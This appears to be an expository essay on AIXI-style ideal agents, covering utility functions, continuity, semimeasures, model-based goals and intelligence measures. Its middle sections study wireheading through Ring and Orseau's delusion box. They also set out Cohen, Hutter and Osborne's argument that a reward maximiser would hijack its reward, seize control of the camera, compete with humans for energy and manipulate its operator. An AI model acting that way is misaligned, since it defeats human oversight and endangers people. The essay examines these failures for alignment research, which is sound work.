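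Wyeth and Hutter illustrate this with an agent that has two actions and no discounting. Its only reward is $1 - 1/t$, which it receives the first time it takes action 1, at step $t$. The reward is 0.5 at step 2, 0.9 at step 10, and 0.99 at step 100. Waiting one more step always increases the reward, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. Mennen used essentially the same example in 2012 and pointed out that an agent that always picks the action with the most promising future would wait at every step and end with 0.

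Wyeth and Hutter's requirement that the utility function be continuous rules out goals like this one. In plain words, a utility function is continuous if the far future matters less and less. For any history, and for any tolerance, however small, there is a step after which no change in what happens could alter the score by more than the tolerance. Formally, if $\omega$ is an infinite history and $\omega_{1:n}$ is its first $n$ steps, then

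$$u(\omega) = \lim_{n\to\infty}\ \inf_{\omega' \sqsupseteq\, \omega_{1:n}} u(\omega') = \lim_{n\to\infty}\ \sup_{\omega' \sqsupseteq\, \omega_{1:n}} u(\omega') ,$$

where $\omega'$ ranges over all the histories that begin in the same way. The worst and the best continuations both close in on the actual score.

A discounted sum of rewards is continuous. If each reward is between 0 and 1 and the reward at step $t$ is multiplied by $2^{-t}$, then all the rewards after step 10 add at most 1/1,024 to the total. The score in the waiting game is not continuous, because waiting forever scores 0, but a history that is identical for the first million steps can score more than 0.999999.

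Continuity guarantees that a best policy exists. Because there are finitely many possible histories of each length, every tolerance has a single step after which nothing can change any score by more than that tolerance. There is also an endless list of policies whose values get closer and closer to the highest value that any policy can approach. Since there are only finitely many first actions, infinitely many policies on the list share one. Of those, infinitely many also respond the same way to each possible first percept, and so on for every later step. These shared choices form one policy, which for any number of steps agrees with policies arbitrarily far down the list. Its value therefore can't fall short of theirs by more than the tolerance, and because the tolerance can be made as small as we like, the policy reaches the highest value.

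The same procedure fails in the waiting game. The policies on the list are "act at step 10", "act at step 100", "act at step 1,000" and so on. At any given step, every policy far enough down the list waits, so the procedure produces a policy that waits forever, which is the worst policy of all.

### Paperclips, forever

Continuity affects the favourite example of the orthogonality thesis, an agent that maximises paperclips. Suppose an immortal agent's utility is the number of paperclips it will ever see, which has no upper limit. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, proved that if such an agent gives some weight to every computable environment, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined, so the agent can't use it to choose between policies.

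A program that shows the agent $10^{100}$ paperclips is only slightly longer than one that shows it $10^{10}$, so its weight is only slightly smaller, but it shows vastly more paperclips. De Blanc proved that as programs get longer, the largest utilities they can produce grow faster than any computable function, while the weights shrink much more slowly. Infinitely many environments therefore each contribute at least 1 to the expected utility, so the sum does not converge.

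Capping the score makes expected utilities finite, but there may still be no best policy. Let the agent's utility be $n/(n+1)$ if it sees $n$ paperclips, which rises towards 1 and never reaches it. Suppose a machine works only once. If the agent waits $t$ steps before starting it, the machine delivers $t$ paperclips, one at each step, and then breaks. The score is $t/(t+1)$, so it is always better to wait another step, as in Wyeth and Hutter's example.

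Counting a paperclip for less the later it comes does work. If each step of delay reduces a paperclip's value by 1%, the utility function is continuous and the agent has a best plan, which is to wait about 69 steps and then start the machine. But this is a slightly different goal. The agent will give up a large number of paperclips in the distant future for a few now, which someone who wanted as many paperclips as possible would object to.

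An agent with a finite lifetime can use a plain count of paperclips as its utility function. Heinisch notes that expected utility is always finite if the lifetime and the set of percepts are both finite. The paperclip maximiser therefore needs either a finite lifetime or a discount rate.

No agent, however intelligent or however built, has a best policy in the waiting game, so the problem is in the goal. Asking for a best policy is like asking for the number of apples on a table to be both odd and even, except that an agent in the waiting game can do almost perfectly. Mennen's remedy is to pick a tiny margin at the start, choose any policy whose expected utility is within that margin of the limit, and follow it for ever. With a margin of one in a million, an agent in the waiting game would act after about a million steps. It would have the goal in every ordinary sense without being optimal.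 The exclusion that follows from De Blanc's result is more serious, because an agent with an unbounded goal can't identify even a nearly best policy.

The condition restricts how scores change with time, not what a goal is about, so a builder can give any scores to the events of the first thousand years. If $u$ is continuous and its highest value is $c$, then $c - u$ is also continuous, so for every goal an immortal AIXI can have, it can also have the exact opposite.

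### When a hypothesis stops predicting

Wyeth and Hutter also had to deal with a problem that the sum of rewards had hidden. Some programs print percepts for a while and then run forever without printing any more, and AIXI can't identify these programs in advance to exclude them from its prior.

Suppose three programs fit the history so far. The first has probability 1/2 and will print red next, the second has probability 1/4 and will print blue, and the third has probability 1/4 and will never print again. The agent gives red a probability of 1/2 and blue a probability of 1/4, which add up to only 3/4. Probabilities that may add up to less than 1 are called a semimeasure.

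In the original AIXI, the missing quarter contributes no further reward. But a general utility function that scores complete histories does not automatically give a score to a history that stops.

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proposed that missing probability is the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. An agent that receives no percept can take no further action, which seems a natural definition of death. They proved that a reward-maximising agent behaves exactly as if the missing probability were its chance of entering a state where it receives a reward of 0 forever.

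AIXI's goal includes a value for death, although nobody wrote it down. Death has an implicit reward of 0. If all other rewards are between 0 and 1, death is the worst outcome, and an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death. If a builder subtracts 1 from each of these rewards, so that they lie between −1 and 0, death becomes the best outcome, and the agent seeks it. In most of decision theory, subtracting a constant from every score makes no difference. It matters here because the implicit reward for death stays at 0 while the others change.

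In Wyeth and Hutter's definition, the utility function scores every finite history as well as every infinite one. A finite history's score is the value of the interaction ending there, so a builder can make the agent's death good, bad or neutral, independently of everything else.

Wyeth and Hutter, however, aren't convinced that missing probability has much to do with death. When a program stops producing output, it has failed as a predictor, but that need not mean anything has happened to the agent. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a post about the paper, Wyeth writes that nobody has sufficiently justified interpreting missing probability as death. Martin and colleagues' own results give some reason for caution, since they proved that as AIXI continues to survive, its estimate of its chance of dying on the path it actually follows tends to 0, even if the true danger at each step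 is considerable. This happens because only the agent's death could be evidence for the hypothesis that the path is dangerous, and the agent can't learn from its own death.

The alternative is to assume that something will happen next and treat the missing probability as ignorance about what. The agent then has a set of probability distributions, one for each way of dividing the missing quarter among the possible continuations. To get a single value for a policy, Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, a way of averaging when probabilities don't add up to 1. Here, it equals the lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set. The agent therefore chooses the policy with the best worst case across the possibilities its hypotheses leave open.

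### A perilous environment

Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment shows how much depends on the interpretation. The agent has two actions, 1 and 2, and its reward is the number of the action. Each time it chooses 2, there is a 1/2 probability that the percept never comes and the interaction ends. Rewards at step $t$ are multiplied by $2^{-t}$.

An agent that always chooses 1 is sure to continue, and its expected utility is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \cdots = 1$. An agent that always chooses 2 receives the reward at step $t$ only if it has got through all $t$ steps, which has a probability of $2^{-t}$. If the end of the interaction is death, its expected utility is

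$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2 \times 2^{-t} \times 2^{-t} = 2\left(\tfrac14 + \tfrac1{16} + \tfrac1{64} + \cdots\right) = \tfrac23 ,$$

so always choosing 1 is better.

Now treat the missing probability as ignorance. The only rewards in this environment are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation that the agent can consider is a reward of 1 at every later step. If the predictions stop at step $t$, which has a probability of $2^{-t}$, that continuation is worth $2^{-t} + 2^{-(t+1)} + \cdots = 2^{-(t-1)}$. This adds

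$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t} \times 2^{-(t-1)} = \tfrac23$$

to the value of always choosing 2, which rises to 4/3. The ranking has reversed. Wyeth and Hutter remark that the Choquet value is higher here because 0 is not among the possible rewards. If it were, the worst continuation would be worth nothing and the value would go back to 2/3.

Solomonoff's simpler remedy was to ignore the programs that stop producing output and scale up the probabilities of the rest until they add up to 1. An agent that did this would see no danger in choosing 2.

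| Treatment of the missing probability | Always choose 1 | Always choose 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, worth nothing further | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, with rewards of 1 or 2 possible | 1 | 4/3 |
| Ignorance, with a reward of 0 also possible | 1 | 2/3 |
| Scaling up the remaining predictions | 1 | 2 |

The environment and the rewards for each action are the same in every row, so a builder who thinks only about rewards for events can get either behaviour, depending on a convention about what silence means. This doesn't count against the claim that any goal can be written into the agent, but a full specification of the goal contains more than a list of what is good and bad. Knowledge-seeking agents have a similar problem. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an example in which missing probability stops an entropy-seeking agent, a relative of the Shannon agent, from seeking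 knowledge even though the hypotheses are deterministic.

### What can be computed

Wyeth and Hutter found an unexpected advantage of the ignorance interpretation. Suppose a utility function is continuous and never negative, and some program can approach its values from below, with estimates that keep improving and never overshoot. They proved that a program can then approach the Choquet value of the best policy in the same way. As with AIXI's choices, this means approaching the value in the limit, not calculating it.

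The result does not hold in general under the death interpretation. It does hold for the ordinary sum of discounted rewards if the rewards are never negative and can be 0, because the death and ignorance interpretations then agree. If a builder reverses the sign of those rewards, the estimates approach the value from above, and typically no program can approach it from below. So a goal and its opposite can differ in how they can be approximated, even though both have a best policy. The earlier *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) also assumes non-negative rewards for its results about value.

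The practical gain is small. Known methods for approximating AIXI need only a weaker property, which Wyeth and Hutter's result doesn't directly improve on. The result also doesn't justify pessimism. Wyeth and Hutter leave that as an open question, along with finding a better way to scale up the remaining probabilities. Wyeth adds in the post that he doesn't expect writing down a safe and useful utility function to be easy.

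### The width of the slot

The table sets out which goals fit into a utility function over histories, when the agent gives weight to every computable environment.

| Goal | Does it fit? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Any scoring of histories, for an agent with a finite lifetime | Yes | There are finitely many policies, so one is best |
| Any continuous scoring of infinite histories, such as discounted rewards or discounted paperclips | Yes | The far future matters less and less, so a best policy exists |
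| The opposite of any goal in the row above | Yes | Reversing a continuous function leaves it continuous |
| A score that no computer could evaluate | Yes, in the definition | AIXI is uncomputable anyway; an agent with limited computing power is another matter |
| The total number of paperclips, for an immortal agent | No | Every policy's expected utility is infinite or undefined |
| Reaching some state eventually, no matter when | Not guaranteed | There may be no best policy, though there are policies as close to the limit as one likes |
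| A limit on the average number of accidents across possible futures | No | It breaks independence |
| Safety at any cost, with speed only to break ties | No, with ordinary numbers | There is no break-even point |
| Being disposed to act well in situations that never arise | No | It makes no difference to any history |
| Facts about the outside world that leave no trace in the agent's percepts | No | Two worlds with the same history get the same score; Mennen's version, which scores programs, can tell them apart |
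| The state of the agent's own body or code | Only as far as percepts reveal it | AIXI's model places the agent outside its environment |

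## Does the agent pursue the goal or only the signal that stands for it?

Suppose a builder wants an agent to fill the world with large diamonds. AIXI has no obvious place for this goal, because a diamond is not a percept. The agent receives camera images, and perhaps a reward each time somebody confirms a new diamond. Yudkowsky uses diamonds as his example of a goal that does not suit every design. He says that AIXI-tl, a version of AIXI with limits on program length and running time, can pursue only direct functions of its sensory data, such as a reward signal, and that it would not be easy to make it pursue diamonds in its environment.

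If an AIXI-like agent can pursue only its own inputs, a builder can give it any preference among those inputs but can't make it pursue diamonds, paperclips or human welfare. In that case, no single ideal design could be given every goal. This wouldn't refute the orthogonality thesis, which requires only that each goal have some possible design that pursues it.

### When reward and task come apart

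*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) makes a similar complaint about the original, reward-maximising AIXI. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter want a system that can solve any solvable task and that people can steer towards a particular one. Rewards can steer it as long as the task brings more reward than anything else the agent could do, including taking control of the reward itself.

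An agent that could overpower the people who reward it could give itself the maximum reward for the rest of its life. Suppose that making diamonds earns 0.9 per step and the maximum is 1. Over a million steps, making diamonds earns 900,000. If the agent instead spends the first 50,000 steps on a takeover, with no reward, and then gets 1 at every step, it earns 950,000. Cohen and his co-authors call this reward hijacking and regard it as the correct behaviour for a reward maximiser. They conclude that AIXI "cannot be made to solve arbitrary tasks".

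The conclusion applies to tasks that people set through rewards, and only if the agent has an opportunity to take control. It leaves open whether a builder could avoid the problem by writing the goal into the agent.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, tested built-in goals as well as rewards, by giving AIXI-like agents an easy way to fool themselves. They divided the environment into an inner environment, which stands for the real world, and a "delusion box" between it and the agent. Each action has two parts: an ordinary action on the inner environment, and a program $d$ for the box. The box runs the program on whatever the inner environment sends back, so the agent sees

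$$o_t = d(a_t, o^{e}_t),$$

where $o^{e}_t$ is the true observation. At first the program changes nothing. The agent has to learn from experience that the box exists and what it does.

Ring and Orseau compared four agents that plan the same way and differ only in their utility functions and in how they weigh the future.

The reward-seeking agent programs the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. Let $p$ be the agent's probability that the box exists, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least $p$ per step. Not using it is worth at most $p\,\bar r + (1-p)$, because even in a world with no box the reward can't exceed 1. The agent will therefore use the box by the time

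$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

If honest work earns 0.5 per step, the agent switches to the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that there is one.

The goal-seeking agent scores 1 when its observations show that it has reached its built-in goal. It can score only once, and each step of delay halves the value. Suppose the box could display the right observations in 3 steps and the real work would take 10. The box is worth at least $p/8$ and the work at most 1/1,024, so the agent uses the box if $p$ exceeds 1/128.

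The prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation, so it programs the box to show a sequence it can predict. The agent makes fewer mistakes learning that a box exists than learning how the entire inner environment works, so it turns to the box first.

The knowledge-seeking agent has the same utility function as the Square agent, so it does best when its history is improbable. The box is a poor source of surprises because the agent's own program determines what it shows. Using it all the time would hide the inner environment, where the agent still has things to learn. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent won't use the box consistently. Their argument covers only an agent that already knows what its environment will do, but they expect a learning agent to behave similarly. They present all of these results as arguments rather than complete proofs.

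The reward-seeking agent can overwrite the reward and leave the rest of each observation unchanged, so it still receives information about the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace the observations themselves, so they lose that information.

The goal-seeking agent is the important case for orthogonality. It receives no rewards, but it still ends up using the box because its utility function depends only on its observations. Replacing rewards with a utility function therefore doesn't prevent the problem. Every agent still pursues the goal it was given and gets the highest score its utility function offers. The mistake is the builder's, who wrote "observe a diamond" but meant "make a diamond".

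### A perfect measure of the goal

In 2022 Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that even a perfect measure of success would not close the gap between the goal and the signal. Cohen explains the argument in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He imagines a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is, and is always right. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward.

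Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has experienced. In what Cohen calls the distal model, the reward is the number on the box. In the proximal model, it is the number the camera records. The agent can test them by putting a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The reward will match the paper, so the distal model is false. After that, the number on the box no longer matters to the agent, which can best secure its reward by controlling what the camera records and stopping anyone from interfering.

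Cohen and Hutter write in an essay in The Decoder that more energy can always reduce the risk that an asteroid, a cosmic ray or a person will damage the camera, so the agent would compete with humans for all the energy available.

The argument has six assumptions:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a human would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it understands the value of finding out which hypothesis is true.
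3. It doesn't begin with an overwhelming bias towards the distal model.
4. Testing the hypotheses is cheap.
5. Some course of action would give it lasting control of its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a less capable opponent at any game that it is possible to win.

AIXI meets the first two by definition. Whether it meets the third depends on program length. Suppose the proximal program is 10 bits longer than the distal one, which gives it a probability of about 1 in 1,025. Honest work earns a reward of 0.5 per step, controlling the camera would earn 1 per step, and the agent has a million steps left. The expected gain from controlling the camera is then 500,000/1,025, or about 488. A test that takes one step of work gives up only 0.5 in reward, so the agent runs it. If the proximal program were 30 bits longer, its probability would be about one in a billion and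 the expected gain about 0.0005, so the agent would never run the test.

Cohen thinks a chess program is in this second position. "I am rewarded for winning at chess" is a far simpler hypothesis than one that includes the Earth, a computer simulating a chess game, and a signal that someone could intercept. The difference in complexity is smaller for an agent that already has to understand cameras and computers to do its job.

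An interviewer suggested that the trainers hold a sheet of paper with a number on it in front of the camera a few times during training, to show the agent that such numbers don't count. Cohen replied that the trainers would need a way to mark those rewards as wrong, such as pressing a button. The proximal model would then still fit the observations if it had an extra clause, "the number the camera sees, unless someone has pressed the button". The clause makes the model's program longer, and he would like researchers to explore whether enough such clauses could make the agent ignore the model.

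The podcast's hosts also raised Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. He argues that training a system with rewards need not produce such an agent, since the rewards may simply strengthen whatever behaviour came before them. Cohen answered that an agent that has to work out new tasks as it goes must treat some of its observations as evidence about what it should do, and it could tamper with those observations. He also doubts that a system could become far better than any human at getting reward without trying to get it.

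Their disagreement is about trained systems. In a later note, Turner limited the essay to training methods that adjust behaviour directly, without a model of the environment. AIXI has a model and by definition chooses actions by adding up predicted rewards, so it is a reward optimiser regardless of who is right about trained systems.

Records of human behaviour are ambiguous in the same way as rewards. In inverse reinforcement learning, an agent watches what people do, infers what they are trying to achieve, and then pursues that goal. Cohen points out that the agent sees only a record of people's actions on some machine. Those actions reliably cause records of human-like behaviour to appear on the machine, and an agent that inferred this was their purpose would seize the machine to make sure the records kept appearing.

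For builders who still want to use rewards, Cohen and his colleagues designed an agent that has nothing to gain from a takeover. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who types messages to it and gives it rewards. The agent tries to maximise only the reward from the current episode, which ends when the operator opens the door. By the time it could affect the outside world, it has already received every reward it was trying to get. Cohen and his colleagues proved that the agent will eventually collect at least as much reward as a human mentor would, assuming that its hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's way of acting.

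This design makes a reward maximiser useful for any task that an operator can judge from inside a room. But the agent still pursues the signal. Cohen accepts that if the operator rewards answers that seem true, the agent might try to manipulate the operator into rewarding false ones.

### Scoring the world instead of the percepts

Wyeth and Hutter cite the takeover argument as a reason to want agents with goals other than reward, but their utility functions still score histories of actions and percepts. *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* had already objected to Heinisch's similar proposal, arguing that such an agent can optimise only over its input and would alter its input channel to see good things instead of making them happen.

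Bill Hibbard's remedy was to score what the agent believes about the world. He uses his dogs as an example. They are out of sight and he can't hear them, so he believes they are resting in the kitchen and are reasonably happy. He bases this judgement on a mental model built from what he has seen and heard. Watching a film about happy dogs would not make him think his own dogs were happier, because he knows films are make-believe.

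*Model-based Utility Functions* turns this into two steps. The agent first finds the program $q_0$ that best explains its history, allowing for the program's length. This program has internal states $z$ that the agent never observes directly. The agent then scores the history by averaging over those states:

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q_0)\; u_{q_0}(h,z).$$

Suppose the agent wants a diamond to be in a vault that it watches through a camera. It can dig for one, which works with probability 0.8, or it can hang a picture of a diamond in front of the camera. After it hangs the picture, its model still gives a 0.1 probability that the vault contains a diamond.

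| Plan | Score for seeing a diamond | Score for a diamond in the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Dig for a diamond | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Hang a picture over the camera | 1 | 0.1 |

The agent that scores the vault starts digging. The picture doesn't fool it, because its history includes its own action of hanging the picture. For this reason, Hibbard stresses that the utility function must depend on actions as well as observations. He showed in two simple examples that the method avoids self-delusion, but he didn't prove it for agents in general.

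A builder can do the same with AIXI's whole mixture of programs. Let $v(q,h)$ be the number of diamonds in the world that program $q$ simulates when the agent takes the actions in $h$. Averaging over the programs that reproduce the history gives

$$u(h) = \frac{\sum_{q} 2^{-\ell(q)}\, v(q,h)}{\sum_{q} 2^{-\ell(q)}} .$$

An agent with a finite lifetime that uses this $u$ makes the same choices as one that scores the simulated worlds directly, because each world contributes to the expected utility in proportion to its weight in both cases. So a function that scores histories can express a goal about diamonds. The objection that AIXI can care only about its inputs is correct for rewards and for functions of observations alone, but not for every function of histories.

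The drawback is that $u$ now depends on the prior. Two programs might print the same percepts forever, even though only one contains a mountain of diamonds beyond the horizon. No evidence could distinguish them, so the agent's estimate of how many diamonds are there would always depend on the lengths of the programs.

A larger difficulty is that somebody has to supply $v$ for every program. One program might simulate carbon atoms, another quantum fields, and a third might contain only rules for producing camera images, with nothing in any of them labeled as a diamond.

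Hibbard distinguishes three situations by how much the builder knows about the environment. If she knows it completely, as in chess, she can write the utility function in terms of a ready-made model. If she knows something about it, as with the physical world, she can give the agent descriptions to match against the model it learns, such as a person's name, address, physical description and photographs. If nothing in the learned model fits the description, the agent fails or has to keep looking. If she knows nothing about the environment, Hibbard says a model-based utility function is impossible to define. AIXI's hypotheses include every computable environment, so a rule for all of them has to work in worlds the builder knows nothing about.

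Even a good description of the goal is only as reliable as the model it is matched to. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard replies that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than self-delusion. For example, he says he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer. That is a fair answer about ordinary mistakes, but a model can predict every percept correctly and still have no part that corresponds to the goal.

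### Translating a goal into a new model

The same problem arises when an agent improves its model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Its builder defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not fundamental and may not appear in the model. Its predictions improve, but it can't evaluate its plans until it works out what its old goal means in the new terms. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology is the set of things that exist according to a model.

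He notes that AIXI avoids such crises because its goal refers to reward, which is part of its percepts, and the possible percepts stay the same whatever model the agent uses. He finds this unsatisfactory because builders care about changes in the world, and reward is only a proxy for those changes.

He proposes translating the goal instead. If $U$ scores the states of the old model, and $\phi$ maps each state of the new model to the old state it most resembles, then $U(\phi(s))$ scores a new state $s$. Where the match is uncertain, $\phi$ gives probabilities over the old states, and the agent averages their scores, weighted by those probabilities.

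De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers the corridor has five cells.

To find the mapping, de Blanc's program searched for translations in both directions between the two models. An agent should be able to translate its position into the other model, predict the effect of a move there, translate the answer back, and get nearly the same result as if it had never switched. The two models should also predict the same views. The search did not use the cells' names. It sometimes got stuck on worse mappings, and the best of ten runs gave the one below. The last column applies the mapping to another goal, which is to stand in the second cell from the left.

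| Cell in the new model | Matching cell in the old model | Score if the goal is the right end | Score if the goal is old cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

For de Blanc's goal, the result is what most people would expect, with the agent going to the right end of the longer corridor. For the other goal, standing in the new middle cell is counted as half as good as standing in the second cell. Nothing in the original goal implies that value. It comes from the method of translation, and a different method could give a different value.

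De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, it assumes that the agent's sensors and movements stay the same, and it takes too much computation for large models. He suggests a builder could specify a goal in one model she understands and have it translated into all the others before switching the agent on. For AIXI, this would mean translating the goal into every program, and nobody has a method for doing that.

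### Any score, or any goal about the world?

A builder can give the ideal agent any score over histories, though the score must be continuous if the agent lives forever. She can also give it any goal about the world if she can specify how well each outcome meets that goal in every world the agent considers possible. She can do this directly if she has a complete model of a single environment. Yudkowsky points out that explicit formulas exist for optimising any given goal when the agent is larger than its environment. That is enough for the weak form of the orthogonality thesis.

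The mathematics guarantees that an agent that starts by treating every computable world as possible can be given a score, but it doesn't supply the score. Part of the difficulty is that nobody knows how to recognise a diamond in an arbitrary program. The goal itself may also be part of the problem, because in some of these worlds there may be no fact about whether a given pattern is a diamond, just as "old cell 2" has no exact counterpart in the longer corridor. Better planning would not settle such a case, so the builder would have to decide what she wanted.

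The separation between goals and world models is therefore one-sided. A builder can change the goal from diamonds to paperclips without changing any predictions, so the design is still goal-agnostic. But if she replaces the world model, she may also have to rewrite the goal, unless it refers only to actions and percepts.

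## Is the agent equally capable whatever its goal?

The orthogonality thesis is about intelligence as well as goals, and a design that accepts any goal could still produce agents that pursue some goals badly. To check for this, we need a measure of capability, but the best-known measure for agents like AIXI has a goal built into it.

### Measuring intelligence by reward

Legg and Hutter turned their definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, write the intelligence of a policy $\pi$ as

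$$\Upsilon_{\xi}(\pi) = \sum_{\nu} w_{\nu}\, V_{\nu}^{\pi} .$$

The sum covers every computable environment $\nu$, each with the weight $w_\nu$ given by the universal prior. The value $V_\nu^\pi$ is the policy's expected discounted reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\xi$ is the weighted mixture of all the environments. A policy's intelligence is therefore its average expected reward across all computable environments, with the simple ones counting most.

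AIXI gets the highest possible score almost by definition, because a policy's average over all the environments equals its expected reward in the mixture, which AIXI maximises. Hutter says AIXI could therefore be called the most intelligent agent. Its score is still less than 1, because one environment is a "hell" that gives a reward of 0 at every step whatever the agent does.

An agent that minimises expected reward gets the lowest score. Leike and Hutter call it AIXI's twin sister, and it has the same world model as AIXI and searches just as far ahead. Relabelling every reward $r$ as $1-r$ would make it a reward maximiser. It comes last only because its goal is the opposite of the one the measure uses.

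Agents with other goals also score badly. In the earlier example with two buttons and a light, the agent didn't know which button produced red or which colour gave a reward. AIXI's expected reward over two presses was 3/2, out of a possible 2. Here is how three other agents would do.

| Agent | Expected reward out of 2 | Score from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | 3/2 | 0.75 |
| An agent that counts red lights | 1 | 0.5 |
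| An agent that tosses a coin for each press | 1 | 0.5 |
| AIXI's twin | 1/2 | 0.25 |

The red-counting agent gets 5/3 red lights on average, the most any agent could get. But red is rewarded only half the time, so the agent's expected reward is ½ × 5/3 + ½ × 1/3 = 1, the same as the coin-tossing agent's.

The Legg–Hutter measure thus rates how well an agent pursues goals that its environment sets. Replacing the reward with the agent's own utility function would give every copy of AIXI the top score for its own goal, by the same reasoning as before, but scores for different goals wouldn't be comparable. If one agent scored 0.9 for diamonds and another scored 0.6 for paperclips, the diamond-maker wouldn't necessarily be more capable, because diamonds might be easier to make and the zero point and unit of a utility function are arbitrary. A fairer comparison would use something that agents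 with almost any goal need, such as accurate prediction.

### Errors of prediction

Suppose the true environment is a program $\ell$ bits long. The program starts with a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, and it never gets a percept wrong, so the agent never discards it. The probability that the agent gives in advance to the whole series of percepts it will in fact receive, given its actions, is therefore at least $2^{-\ell}$. If $p_t$ is the probability it gives to the percept at step $t$ just before that percept arrives, then

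$$p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n \;\ge\; 2^{-\ell} .$$

Every step at which $p_t$ is one half or less cuts the product at least in half. There can be at most $\ell$ such steps, however long the agent runs. In a world with a 1,000-bit program, there are at most 1,000 such steps, which is a little better than the bound of 1,386 from Solomonoff's inequality.

The bound contains no reward or utility function. The actions enter only as inputs, so the reasoning is the same whether the agent chose them to collect reward, to avoid it, or at random. Leike and Hutter note that switching to a different reference machine changes the number of errors only by a constant, which depends on the length of the program one machine needs to imitate the other.

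In this sense, the agent learns equally well whatever its goal. But the bound counts only errors in predicting percepts the agent receives. An agent that only ever sees a blank wall may make hardly any errors while knowing almost nothing.

### The goal decides what the agent finds out

Suppose an agent has two levers. The first always lights a green lamp. The second either lights a gold lamp every time or never does anything, and the agent gives each possibility a probability of 1/2. Pulling the second lever once would show the agent which possibility is true, but whether it does so depends on its utility function.

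| Utility function | Does the agent try the second lever? |
|---|---|
| The same score for every history | It has no reason to, and no reason not to |
| The information gained about which hypothesis is true | Yes, at once |
| 0.9 for each green light, 1 for each gold light | Yes, if it has at least 10 steps left |
| 1 for each green light, nothing for gold | No |

In the third row, with $n$ steps left, pulling the first lever every time is worth $0.9n$. If the agent tries the second lever first, half the time it gets gold for all $n$ steps, and half the time it wastes one step and then goes back to green. That is worth $\tfrac12 n + \tfrac12 \times 0.9(n-1)$, which is higher than $0.9n$ when $n$ is greater than 9.

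For the agent in the first row, every policy has the same expected utility, so its behaviour depends entirely on the tie-breaking rule its builder chose. If that rule is to take the first option on the list, the agent will pull the first lever forever. The agent in the second row is a knowledge-seeking agent.

All four agents have the same world model and planner, but after a year in a complicated world they would know very different things. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* observes that what organisms learn depends on what they need, and this example shows that the same is true of ideal agents.

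It is less clear that the ignorant agent is less intelligent. Yudkowsky's test for the strong form of the orthogonality thesis compares an agent with a paid superintelligence. If the pay were the same whatever happened, the superintelligence would have no use for the second lever either. The constant-utility agent can also still learn. If its builder gave it a new utility function after a year, it would start exploring as soon as that seemed useful, and the limit on its lifetime errors would be the same as before. It would have lost a year and any opportunities that closed during it.

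For an observer, though, knowledge and goals would no longer be independent. Someone who met the four agents after a year and found that one had never touched the second lever could conclude it probably wasn't a knowledge-seeker.

### A prior that nothing corrects

An agent explores only when its current beliefs make exploring look worthwhile. If it is convinced that pulling the second lever would be disastrous, it won't pull it, so it will never discover that it was wrong. Leike and Hutter proved that a badly chosen reference machine can leave AIXI convinced that deviating from one arbitrary way of behaving would be disastrous.

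Let $\pi$ be any computable policy, such as "always pull the first lever", and let $\xi$ be an ordinary universal mixture. Now define an environment $\nu$ that produces the same percepts as $\xi$, with the same probabilities, for as long as the agent follows $\pi$. The first time the agent does anything else, $\nu$ pays a reward of 0 and goes on doing so forever. Leike and Hutter combine the two:

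$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi .$$

The result is still a universal mixture, because every computable environment has some weight in it. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the weights are 0.5 and 0.005, so the agent starts out 99% sure that it is in $\nu$. As long as it follows $\pi$, the two parts of the mixture predict the same percepts, so no evidence can shift its confidence. Even if everything went perfectly in the other 1% of cases, the expected value of departing from $\pi$ would be less than 0.01 of the maximum reward. The agent therefore follows $\pi$ as long as it expects $\pi$ to earn more than 0.01 of the maximum.

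Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior because fear of hell makes the agent conform to an arbitrary ideology. In one of their examples, the agent earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly. If $\pi$ gets every third bit right, a dogmatic AIXI will do the same, and an agent that guessed at random would earn more reward. The problem disappears if the agent cares only about its next reward, since threats about the future then don't affect its choices. Nearly any agent that learns by updating a prior, not just AIXI, can get stuck this way if its builder can weight the hypotheses freely.

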